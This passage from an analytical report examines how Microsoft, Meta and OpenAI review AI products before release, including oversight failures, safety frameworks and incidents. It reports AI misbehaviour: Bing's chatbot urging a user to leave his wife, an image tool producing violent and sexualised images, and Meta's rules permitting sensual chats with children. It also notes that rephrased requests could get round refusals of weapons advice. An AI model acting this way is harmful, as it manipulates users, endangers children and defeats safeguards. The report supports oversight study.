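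The office's Sensitive Uses team sorts the reports and reviews each qualifying project with the people building it and their champion. It reads the impact assessment, questions the project team and consults specialists. Especially novel or consequential cases go to a panel of Microsoft experts in fields such as engineering, law and human rights, who advise the Sensitive Uses team. The Sensitive Uses team then issues requirements the project must meet to go ahead, in addition to those in the Standard. Microsoft can also decline the project.

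Reporting is compulsory and the reviewers' conditions are binding, so the process counts as required review. But it relies on employees to recognise a sensitive use, and *Governing AI* does not explain who settles a disagreement between the reviewers and a senior product executive. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council that oversees the office. Scott also had a large part in bringing OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products, so he had a strong interest in launching what the reviewers examined.

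### What Microsoft refused or restricted

Microsoft's best-known refusals concern face recognition. At a Stanford conference in April 2019, Smith said the company had refused to sell the technology to a police force or to put it on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated "not free". Microsoft did supply it to an American prison, where the company expected its use to be limited and to improve safety, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019).

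Microsoft credits a Sensitive Uses review for its refusal to provide a California police force with real-time face recognition for body cameras and dashboard cameras. Microsoft's training course appears to describe the same case in more detail, but with a different ending. A law enforcement agency wanted help identifying drivers at traffic stops, checking people into prison and confirming prisoners' identities as they moved around. The working group rejected the use at traffic stops as premature. It allowed a trial inside the prison if humans kept control, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. In this account, the customer dropped the traffic stop plan after Microsoft explained the problems, which shows that a review can stop a project without anyone recording a refusal.

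Reviews probably end in conditions more often than in refusal. After several reviews of Custom Neural Voice, which produces a synthetic copy of a person's voice, Microsoft restricted it to approved customers with acceptable purposes and required the speaker's consent. Reviews like these led to a wider Limited Access policy, under which customers must apply to use certain services and disclose how they intend to use them.

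Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the review of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. Reviewers worried that the summary might include findings the radiologist had never made. The product team kept the feature off by default and made it impossible to file a draft in a patient's record until the radiologist had signed it. In 2026 reviewers examined Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. It must ask the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions gave permission.

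The office also restricts some uses in advance. After the EU banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft added them to its internal list of restricted uses and sent engineering teams a questionnaire about systems already on the market. Experts followed up on doubtful answers, so the check did not depend on someone volunteering a concern. Microsoft did not say how many systems it had to change.

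### What the yearly counts show

Microsoft publishes more figures about its reviews than most AI companies, though it changes what it counts from year to year. *Governing AI* gave the first total, over 600 Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2019 and May 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) gave over 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. The 2025 report said that 77% of the previous year's cases involved generative AI. By June 2026 the total was over 1,900. Subtracting earlier totals from later ones gives figures for most of the periods Microsoft didn't report separately.

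| Period | Sensitive Uses cases | Cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2022 | about 450 | 13 |
| July 2022 to May 2023 | almost 150 | 14 |
| All of 2023 | 300 | 25 |
| Early 2024 to June 2025 | about 550 | 30 to 40 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | over 450 | 38 |

The monthly rate has roughly tripled. Microsoft also reviews generative AI products before release, whether or not they count as sensitive uses. It handled more than 1,300 of these cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500, or about ten every working day, in the year to June 2026.

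Required review has almost certainly brought more projects to the reviewers, since an optional service would probably not have attracted 2,500 submissions in a year from teams under pressure to launch. It is less clear whether a larger share of Microsoft's risky projects is now reviewed, because the company has also released far more AI products. To estimate that share, Microsoft could check a random sample of projects that nobody reported as sensitive and count how many should have been reported.

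The totals don't measure what the reviews achieved. They don't separate projects that Microsoft refused from those it delayed, changed or approved as submitted, and they omit any cases where an executive overruled the reviewers. The detailed examples, such as Smart Impression and Copilot Cowork, are mostly of products that launched.

The counts are also a poor measure of how thorough the reviews were. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and an automated system uses the answers to choose which requirements apply. Microsoft has added quality checks to this process, but if a team misunderstands its product, the review may still be too light. The company's AI Red Team, whose members attack products to find their faults, carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. That is about one for every 25 generative AI reviews, so most products had to rely on other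 tests. This may be sensible, since many submissions are small updates, but a completed review can involve anything from a questionnaire to weeks of attacks by experts.

### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting hostile and bizarre replies from the chatbot. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

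The chatbot had been through extensive review. According to Microsoft, responsible AI teams had worked for months with GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind it, and experts had repeatedly tried to make both the model and the finished product misbehave. The company limited the preview to a small group to find problems before a wider release. Microsoft acknowledged that harmful replies are hard to identify in long conversations, because each reply depends on what came before.

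On 15 February Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into an unsuitable tone. The company said it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for social entertainment. Two days later it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. Scott told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

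Scott was reasonable to value a limited release, and Microsoft acted on the fault within days. But testers can also hold two-hour conversations in a laboratory. Microsoft had also already tried a GPT-4 version of Bing on users in India, without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Reviewers did examine the product, so the failure was mainly one of detection. Much as in the invented example of the medicine chatbot, the fault appeared in long conversations, which the tests had not prepared the company for.

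### The end of the Ethics and Society team

A month after the Bing launch, Microsoft laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team, as the newsletter Platformer first reported. The team had worked with product groups to turn the company's AI principles into design decisions. It had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. According to Platformer, John Montgomery, the vice-president who announced that change, told staff that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

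Microsoft replied that it had spent six years adding people responsible for AI ethics to its product teams and central office. Its later figures support part of this claim. Microsoft says its responsible AI community grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023, after the layoffs.

Those numbers do not show whether anyone took over the team's work. A former member told Platformer that product staff would read the central office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job was to show them how. The team also looked for harms that were not yet on any list. Before the launch of Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, the team warned in a memo that the tool could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. It suggested blocking artists' names from requests. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool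 with the public without adopting the team's suggestions, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the concerns.

Losing the team probably made Microsoft less able to detect harms for which nobody had yet written a test. Bing is only weak evidence of this. According to the New York Times report that also described Google's rush to launch Bard, the remaining members met daily with the Bing team. After the launch, they recorded concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its errors or take it for a person. They were close to the product and still did not prevent its behaviour, though a team of 30 would have had more time to test it. The image memo is more informative because the advisers did identify a harm before launch. If the employees' account is right, Microsoft did not act on that warning, and a larger advisory team might have produced more warnings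 without changing the outcome.

Microsoft's champions still do some of the team's work inside product groups, and the early assessments the Standard requires may make up for some of the work they don't do.

### An engineer's complaint about Copilot Designer

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager who did not work on the company's image generator, began testing it in his spare time. The tool, Copilot Designer (formerly Bing Image Creator), produced violent and sexualised pictures, as well as images of teenagers with assault rifles, sometimes in response to harmless requests. Jones reported his findings internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which made the underlying model. Jones said Microsoft's lawyers told him to take down an open letter he had published to OpenAI.

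On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, CNBC reported. He said he had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and stop rating the app as suitable for everyone. He told CNBC that the product team received over 1,000 feedback messages a day and had the resources to deal with only the worst problems.

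Microsoft said it had "robust internal reporting channels" for such concerns and appreciated employees' efforts to test its technology. It had said earlier that the techniques Jones first reported did not bypass the safety filters in its own image products. Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that Jones and CNBC had used, but CNBC found that others still produced violent images.

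Jones's experience shows the limits of a review that ends at launch. He was in effect an adviser with no authority over the product, and Microsoft knew of his concerns for about three months before it blocked those requests. It responded quickly after the publicity, which suggests that at least some of the fixes were easy. Retraining the model to remove the remaining problems would have been much harder.

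Two months later, a test published by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, also found faults in a related app, Microsoft Designer. NewsGuard tried to make the app illustrate well-known false stories about politics and elections, and 12% of the 275 images contained problematic content. Microsoft improved the filters, repeated requests that had caused problems and reported a rate of 3.6%. This is an improvement, but repeating known requests does not test how well the filters would handle new ones.

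### Services for an Israeli military unit

In May 2025, after employees had protested against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, the company said it had found no evidence that the military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

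Microsoft opened a new review, and on 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that its own records supported parts of the Guardian's account. He also said Microsoft had not looked at the customer's data, because it promises customers privacy, and thanked the Guardian for information the company could not have obtained itself. The newspaper reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

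The review process failed here mainly because its scope was limited. Employees must report a sensitive use when Microsoft staff help develop or deploy an AI system, but a customer can buy ordinary storage, build a surveillance system on it, and add AI later. Even a strict review before the sale could have approved a use that the customer later changed.

Microsoft's privacy promise is a good reason not to read customers' files. It could still ask military and intelligence customers to declare their intended uses, as it already does for face recognition under Limited Access, and investigate when their use of storage or AI services doesn't match the declaration. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. That could help in similar cases, since employees had been protesting its contracts with the Israeli military for more than a year before the Guardian's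 report.

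## Meta's risk review under a regulator's order

Unlike Microsoft, which chose to make review mandatory, Meta did so under a regulator's order. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $5 billion penalty against the company, then called Facebook, and ordered it to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch. Meta runs similar reviews of risks the order does not cover, such as harm to minors.

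### What the order requires

The FTC alleged that Facebook had deceived users about their control over their data, in breach of a 2012 order. It began investigating after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through a quiz app. The 2012 order had already required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire outside assessors. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reported that the programme's controls worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook learned of the Cambridge Analytica problem during that period.

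Under the new order, the company must carry out a privacy review before it introduces or changes any product, service or practice, including those of Instagram and WhatsApp, and must record the review (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2019). Several people must vouch for or check the privacy programme, and the order shields some of them from the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The table draws on summaries by the FTC, JD Supra and Security Magazine.

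| Who | Duty | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officers | Run the programme and certify every quarter that the company follows it | Only the board's privacy committee can remove them |
| Zuckerberg | Certifies the same thing separately | Faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certification |
| Privacy committee of independent directors | Reviews the programme every year and meets the assessor every quarter | Shareholders can remove members only for cause and by a two-thirds vote |
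| Outside assessor | Examines the programme every two years for 20 years | Needs FTC approval, may not rely on management's assertions, and meets the committee without management |

The two-thirds rule mattered because Zuckerberg controlled more than half of the shareholder votes, but less than two-thirds.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it let Facebook decide how much privacy was appropriate and held the company accountable only for documenting the decision. That would be symbolic compliance written into a legal order, similar to what Waldman later reported from fieldwork in technology companies.

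The new assessor was more critical than the old one. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme. Under the existing order, the assessor could report a weak review but could not delay a launch because of it. The FTC proposed changing this by barring Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged the agency in court.

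### How a product passes through review

Suppose a team wants Instagram to suggest friends from the contacts on a user's phone. The team describes what data the feature collects, why it needs them and how long it will keep them. Privacy specialists, lawyers and policy staff then identify the risks and set conditions. They might require the user's consent and the deletion of contacts who have no account. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to senior product leaders and, if necessary, to Zuckerberg. Before launch, technical reviewers check that the engineers have met the conditions.

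Meta uses a second review, which it calls an integrity review, to check whether a change could harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. People did almost all of the work in both reviews until 2025, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025).

By Meta's count, the privacy review handled more than 1,000 products, features and data practices a month, or around 50 every working day. Given that volume, reach was probably high for privacy risks, since the order covers every change and a false certification can be a crime. Zuckerberg's liability gives him more reason to make sure that reviews take place than to care how good they are, because he can truthfully certify that the company carried out a review even if it missed something.

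### The end of the Responsible AI team

Meta also had a Responsible AI team, which it set up in 2019 to look for problems such as unfairness in its AI systems. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken it up, moving most members to the division that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI. Layoffs had already shrunk the team, and Business Insider had reported that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other teams before carrying out its proposals.

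The move may have let some members influence products earlier, like the privacy staff whom Bamberger and Mulligan found inside business units. But a powerful privacy chief supported those staff, whereas someone who joins a product team alone depends on its managers for promotion. Meta needs the board committee's consent to remove a privacy compliance officer, but it could disperse this team with an internal announcement because no order protected it.

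### Automating most of the decisions

In May 2025 NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The plan covered important changes to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people could share content. Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

In the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, which lists the risks an AI system has identified and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself confirms that it has met them. People no longer review projects by default, but they still do so if a project raises new risks or the team asks for their opinion. Meta still requires a review, but for many products expert attention is now optional, as it is in the advisory model.

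Meta argued that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new and complicated ones. It said it had spent over $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. The Decoder reported in *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* that products in the EU would continue to go through a separate process.

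The argument has some merit, because many changes resemble hundreds of earlier ones, and a reviewer who sees 50 routine forms may pay little attention to the one that matters. Software applies the same rule to every form. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, but that people would have to check the systems.

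Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them primarily on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. Another former executive expected faster launches with less scrutiny to create more risk. A current employee called the plan irresponsible because the reviewers were there to provide a human view of what could go wrong.

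Whether Meta or its critics are right depends mainly on how well the system separates routine cases from unusual ones. If it decides 900 of 1,000 cases a month and wrongly treats a hypothetical 2% of them as routine, 18 products a month launch without the expert review they needed. A better AI model would not necessarily fix this, because it would still rely on the team's questionnaire answers. A team that has overlooked a risk will leave it out, just as the engineer with the medicine chatbot answered only what was on the form.

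Meta also said, in a report on moderating users' posts, that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas". Deciding whether a post breaks a written rule is easier to automate than predicting how a new feature might hurt someone, and much easier to check afterwards.

Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions. The most useful audit would give experts a random sample of questionnaires without the system's verdicts, let them question the teams, and count the serious risks the system missed. Meta has not published such a count.

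In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, over 100 of them according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for Meta's products, wrote in a memo that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process and no longer needed as many people. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists the programme managers for product risk among the teams affected.

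The cuts weaken Meta's argument but do not refute it. Automation was supposed to give experts more time for difficult cases, and Meta used at least part of the time saved to cut staff. The remaining experts may still have more time per case if the number of cases they handle fell by a larger percentage than the number of experts. Meta has not published either figure.

### Chatbot rules that several departments approved

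Critics of automation wanted people to keep making these judgements, but people at Meta had approved an indefensible rule that let chatbots hold "sensual" chats with children. Reuters reported this in August 2025 in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*. The rule appeared in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined the chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

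The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, though not to describe sexual actions during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. They also allowed it to comment on a child's attractiveness, give false medical information, and argue that black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its wider policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them. In a later letter, Senator Edward Markey's office complained that Meta had not changed the rules until they became public. Markey had written to Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots as early as September 2023.

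Nobody outside Meta has seen a record of who read which passage or what they said about it, so any explanation of the approval is partly guesswork. The document's length is one likely reason. In 200 pages, a lawyer may look for legal exposure, a policy specialist for political trouble, and an engineer for rules too vague to train a model on. Each can approve in good conscience and assume that someone else has considered whether the rules are decent. Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence predicts this, and adding another approving department might only strengthen the assumption. This explanation does not easily excuse the chief ethicist, whose job presumably included considering whether the rules were decent.

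The way the standards were written may also have made the rule look stricter than it was. According to the standards, they described the limit of what was acceptable, not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" answers. A reviewer who saw the permission next to a ban on describing sexual acts could have read the whole passage as a restriction. Social media companies are used to setting such limits on what their users post. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it. Reviewers who carried over habits from content moderation could have missed that distinction.

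Commercial pressure may explain why Meta did not set a stricter rule. In a second article published the same day, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious in introducing AI companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on the claim. If the account is accurate, anyone proposing a stricter rule would have been arguing against the chief executive's known wishes, as Google's reviewers were with Bard.

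Meta withdrew the passages within weeks of a reporter's questions and did not defend them. Some of the approvers either had not read them properly or had not imagined that anyone outside the company would. In the interview studies, some ethics staff asked colleagues what would happen if ProPublica found out about a product. Asking that about these passages would probably have been enough to stop them from being approved.

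A mistake in a standard does more damage than a mistake in a single review. Even a careful tester applying these rules would have had to pass a chatbot that flirted with a twelve-year-old. The FTC's privacy review was unlikely to help either, since it covers how the company handles people's data, not what a chatbot tells them. Meta responded to the criticism with new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots.

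### The 2026 settlement on young users

State attorneys general also sued Meta in 2023 over its treatment of young people. They alleged that the company had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use, knew this harmed young people, and misled the public about it. A trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended in a settlement eight days later. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) reported in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the settlement the day it was reached, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

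Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 states and other jurisdictions. About $5 billion of this depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

The FTC order had required a procedure but left the product decisions to Meta. The settlement specifies many of them. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from these users and stop offering them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An inspector can check whether a time limit works far more easily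 than how carefully a reviewer considered compulsive use. But fixed rules cover only the features they list. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not address infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user scrolls.

For five years, an independent auditor will evaluate how Meta carries out the settlement's terms and how well they work, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never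 see the data. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted obligations based on independent measurements of the harm young people experience.

If the states' main allegation was true, Meta already knew about the harm and failed to act, so better reviews alone would not have protected these users. That is an argument for giving outsiders the power to require changes, which the settlement does for the features it names. The settlement mainly concerns social media, but Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

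### Who approves Meta's most advanced models

Meta has a separate safety framework for its most capable AI models. The first version appeared in February 2025, and Meta announced the current one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, which is new in this version. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability.

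Staff first assess a model without its safeguards and place it in one of three categories. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe described in the framework, such as a cyberattack with mass casualties. It is "critical" if continued development alone could substantially contribute to one, or if releasing the model would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk. All other models are "moderate or lower". Meta may release a high-risk model only after its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate.

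The 2025 version required staff to stop developing a critical model. The current one allows development to continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels" and safeguards are in place. The change may be sensible, since developers sometimes have to work on a model to make it safer. It also substitutes Meta's own judgement for an instruction that an outsider could check.

Meta's framework identifies who can refuse a release, while Google's does not. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk category. One passage says that either of them may then approve the model, demand more tests or require more safeguards, but another says that deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director works under the Chief AI Officer. Alexandr Wang, who became the first Chief AI Officer when Meta created the post in 2025, also led Superintelligence Labs, the division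 that builds the models. The Columbia board had recommended the opposite arrangement for NASA, in which the people who judged safety had no responsibility for the schedule.

These two executives face some checks. According to the framework, Meta requires a risk review for new launches across the company, an internal governance function periodically examines its risk management, and the board of directors oversees compliance. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, with protection against retaliation. All such reports will go to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so a complaint that the Chief AI Officer had approved an unsafe model would reach that officer.

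The framework has already affected one release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) says the model reached the high-risk category before Meta added safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta concluded that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released the model. Because the model had crossed the threshold, Meta had to justify its safeguards in a public document, which the old Responsible AI team had no power to demand. But the preparedness and alignment team of Superintelligence Labs helped write the report, so the division that built the model also helped judge whether it was safe to release.

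## OpenAI's advisory group and its record to mid-2026

OpenAI requires its staff to test its most capable models before release. The Safety Advisory Group, named in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), assesses the results but can only advise. Because someone else makes the decision, any override of the group's advice should at least be visible inside the company, whereas at Meta the executive who approves an advanced model also runs the division that builds it.

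### From test results to a decision

The framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic training who want to create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had.

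Before a release, staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group, whose members come from across the company, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could happen, the protections against each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

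OpenAI's leadership, meaning chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates, receives the recommendation and makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

On most of the five questions that separate the two models, this is a compliance system. A written condition and written thresholds govern when a review happens and how risk is judged, and OpenAI must document the group's recommendation and reasoning. But leadership can reject that recommendation. The framework states that leadership can also decide without the group taking part, because the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, so a chief executive who dislikes the group's advice can appoint different people the following year.

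The release rule is also unclear. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the advisory group assesses whether they do, but leadership may accept "any residual risks". If the group finds the safeguards insufficient and Altman accepts the remaining risk, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI has broken its rule or applied it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, objects that "sufficiently" does not specify a level of assurance. Its author expects OpenAI to do whatever its leaders want, and doubts that the advisory group or the board would object, or would succeed if they did.

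The process has had some effect. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The choice was cautious but also fairly easy, since OpenAI could add the safeguards and still launch.

### What changed after 2023

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). That version already gave leadership the final say and barred the advisory group from blocking decisions by delay, but much of the rest later changed.

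| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Left to other company policies |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks the launch warrants it and testing is available |
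| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | Lower priority |
| Information for the board | Documents arrive without the board having to ask | A board committee gets "visibility" and can demand reports |
| Appointments to the advisory group | By leadership, in consultation with the board | By leadership |
| A rival's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, on conditions |

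The old version was stricter in some ways but weaker in how it tested safeguards. It repeated the tests for dangerous abilities on the model with its safeguards in place, so a model that refused a plain request for weapons advice could pass even if users could get the same advice by rephrasing. OpenAI later called this approach flawed. The new version calls for evidence about each safeguard and also covers some AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The outside critique supports both changes.

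According to the same critique, OpenAI never carried out the audits it promised in 2023, and the new wording is weaker but more honest. If so, removing the promise changed little in practice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to the newsletter Obsolete. He cited an earlier promise to test versions of a model given extra training in dangerous tasks, to show what a determined attacker might get out of it.

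The changes concerning the board may matter most to the advisory group. Under the 2023 process, the group's chair sent each case to both leadership and the board, so directors could learn of a disagreement without relying on Altman to mention it. The 2025 text does not repeat that step, so even a committee that can demand any report has to know which one to ask for.

Like the similar passage in Google's framework, the clause on rivals rests on the reasoning that strict safeguards prevent little harm if a rival's equivalent model has none. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets conditions for relaxing the company's requirements. OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom, but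 a company with much stronger safeguards than its rival could drop most of the difference and still meet the last one. The advisory group also considers rivals' models when it ordinarily judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much those models affected the judgement.

### The India test and the safety board

Before OpenAI created the advisory group, it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that was supposed to approve new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied the test had happened, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

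OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. That winter, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one.

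The Deployment Safety Board had more formal power than the Safety Advisory Group has now, yet users in India got the model before the board had approved it. The board's veto could not stop a launch that went ahead without its review. The directors were best placed to impose a penalty, but they did not know about the breach.

A second episode emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, when Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, apparently referring to the same episode, alleged in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Murati and Musk are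 not neutral, since both have AI companies that compete with OpenAI, but sworn testimony from an executive who was part of the conversation is stronger evidence than most of what is known about internal reviews.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 because they distrusted him, but took him back after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Natasha McCauley, who had voted for the dismissal, testified that directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. OpenAI's first safety framework appeared a month after the dismissal and gave the board the power to reverse a decision to release a model.

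Reversing a launch is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so the board might find that power easier to use. It would still need accurate information and the confidence to confront an executive whose job the staff had just saved. When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. By September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor, had become its chair.

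### Less time to test

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, one of the first major models released under the framework. The Sun Journal carried a report that the testing team had very little time to finish its tests. An OpenAI representative said that the team had the full support of top executives, and that they had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. That precaution was sensible, but it helps only if the shortened tests are good enough to detect serious problems.

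The pressure seems to have continued. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that describing the testing as reduced was not very fair.

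Less time does not necessarily mean worse tests, because software can put thousands of questions to a model in the time an expert needs for a few. According to the 2025 framework, OpenAI relies more on automated tests because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. But automated tests can find only the kinds of fault that someone has already thought to measure. Deep dives could find others, but they are the hardest tests to fit into a few days. A shorter schedule may therefore reduce detection most for new dangers, while the Capabilities Report looks as complete as before.

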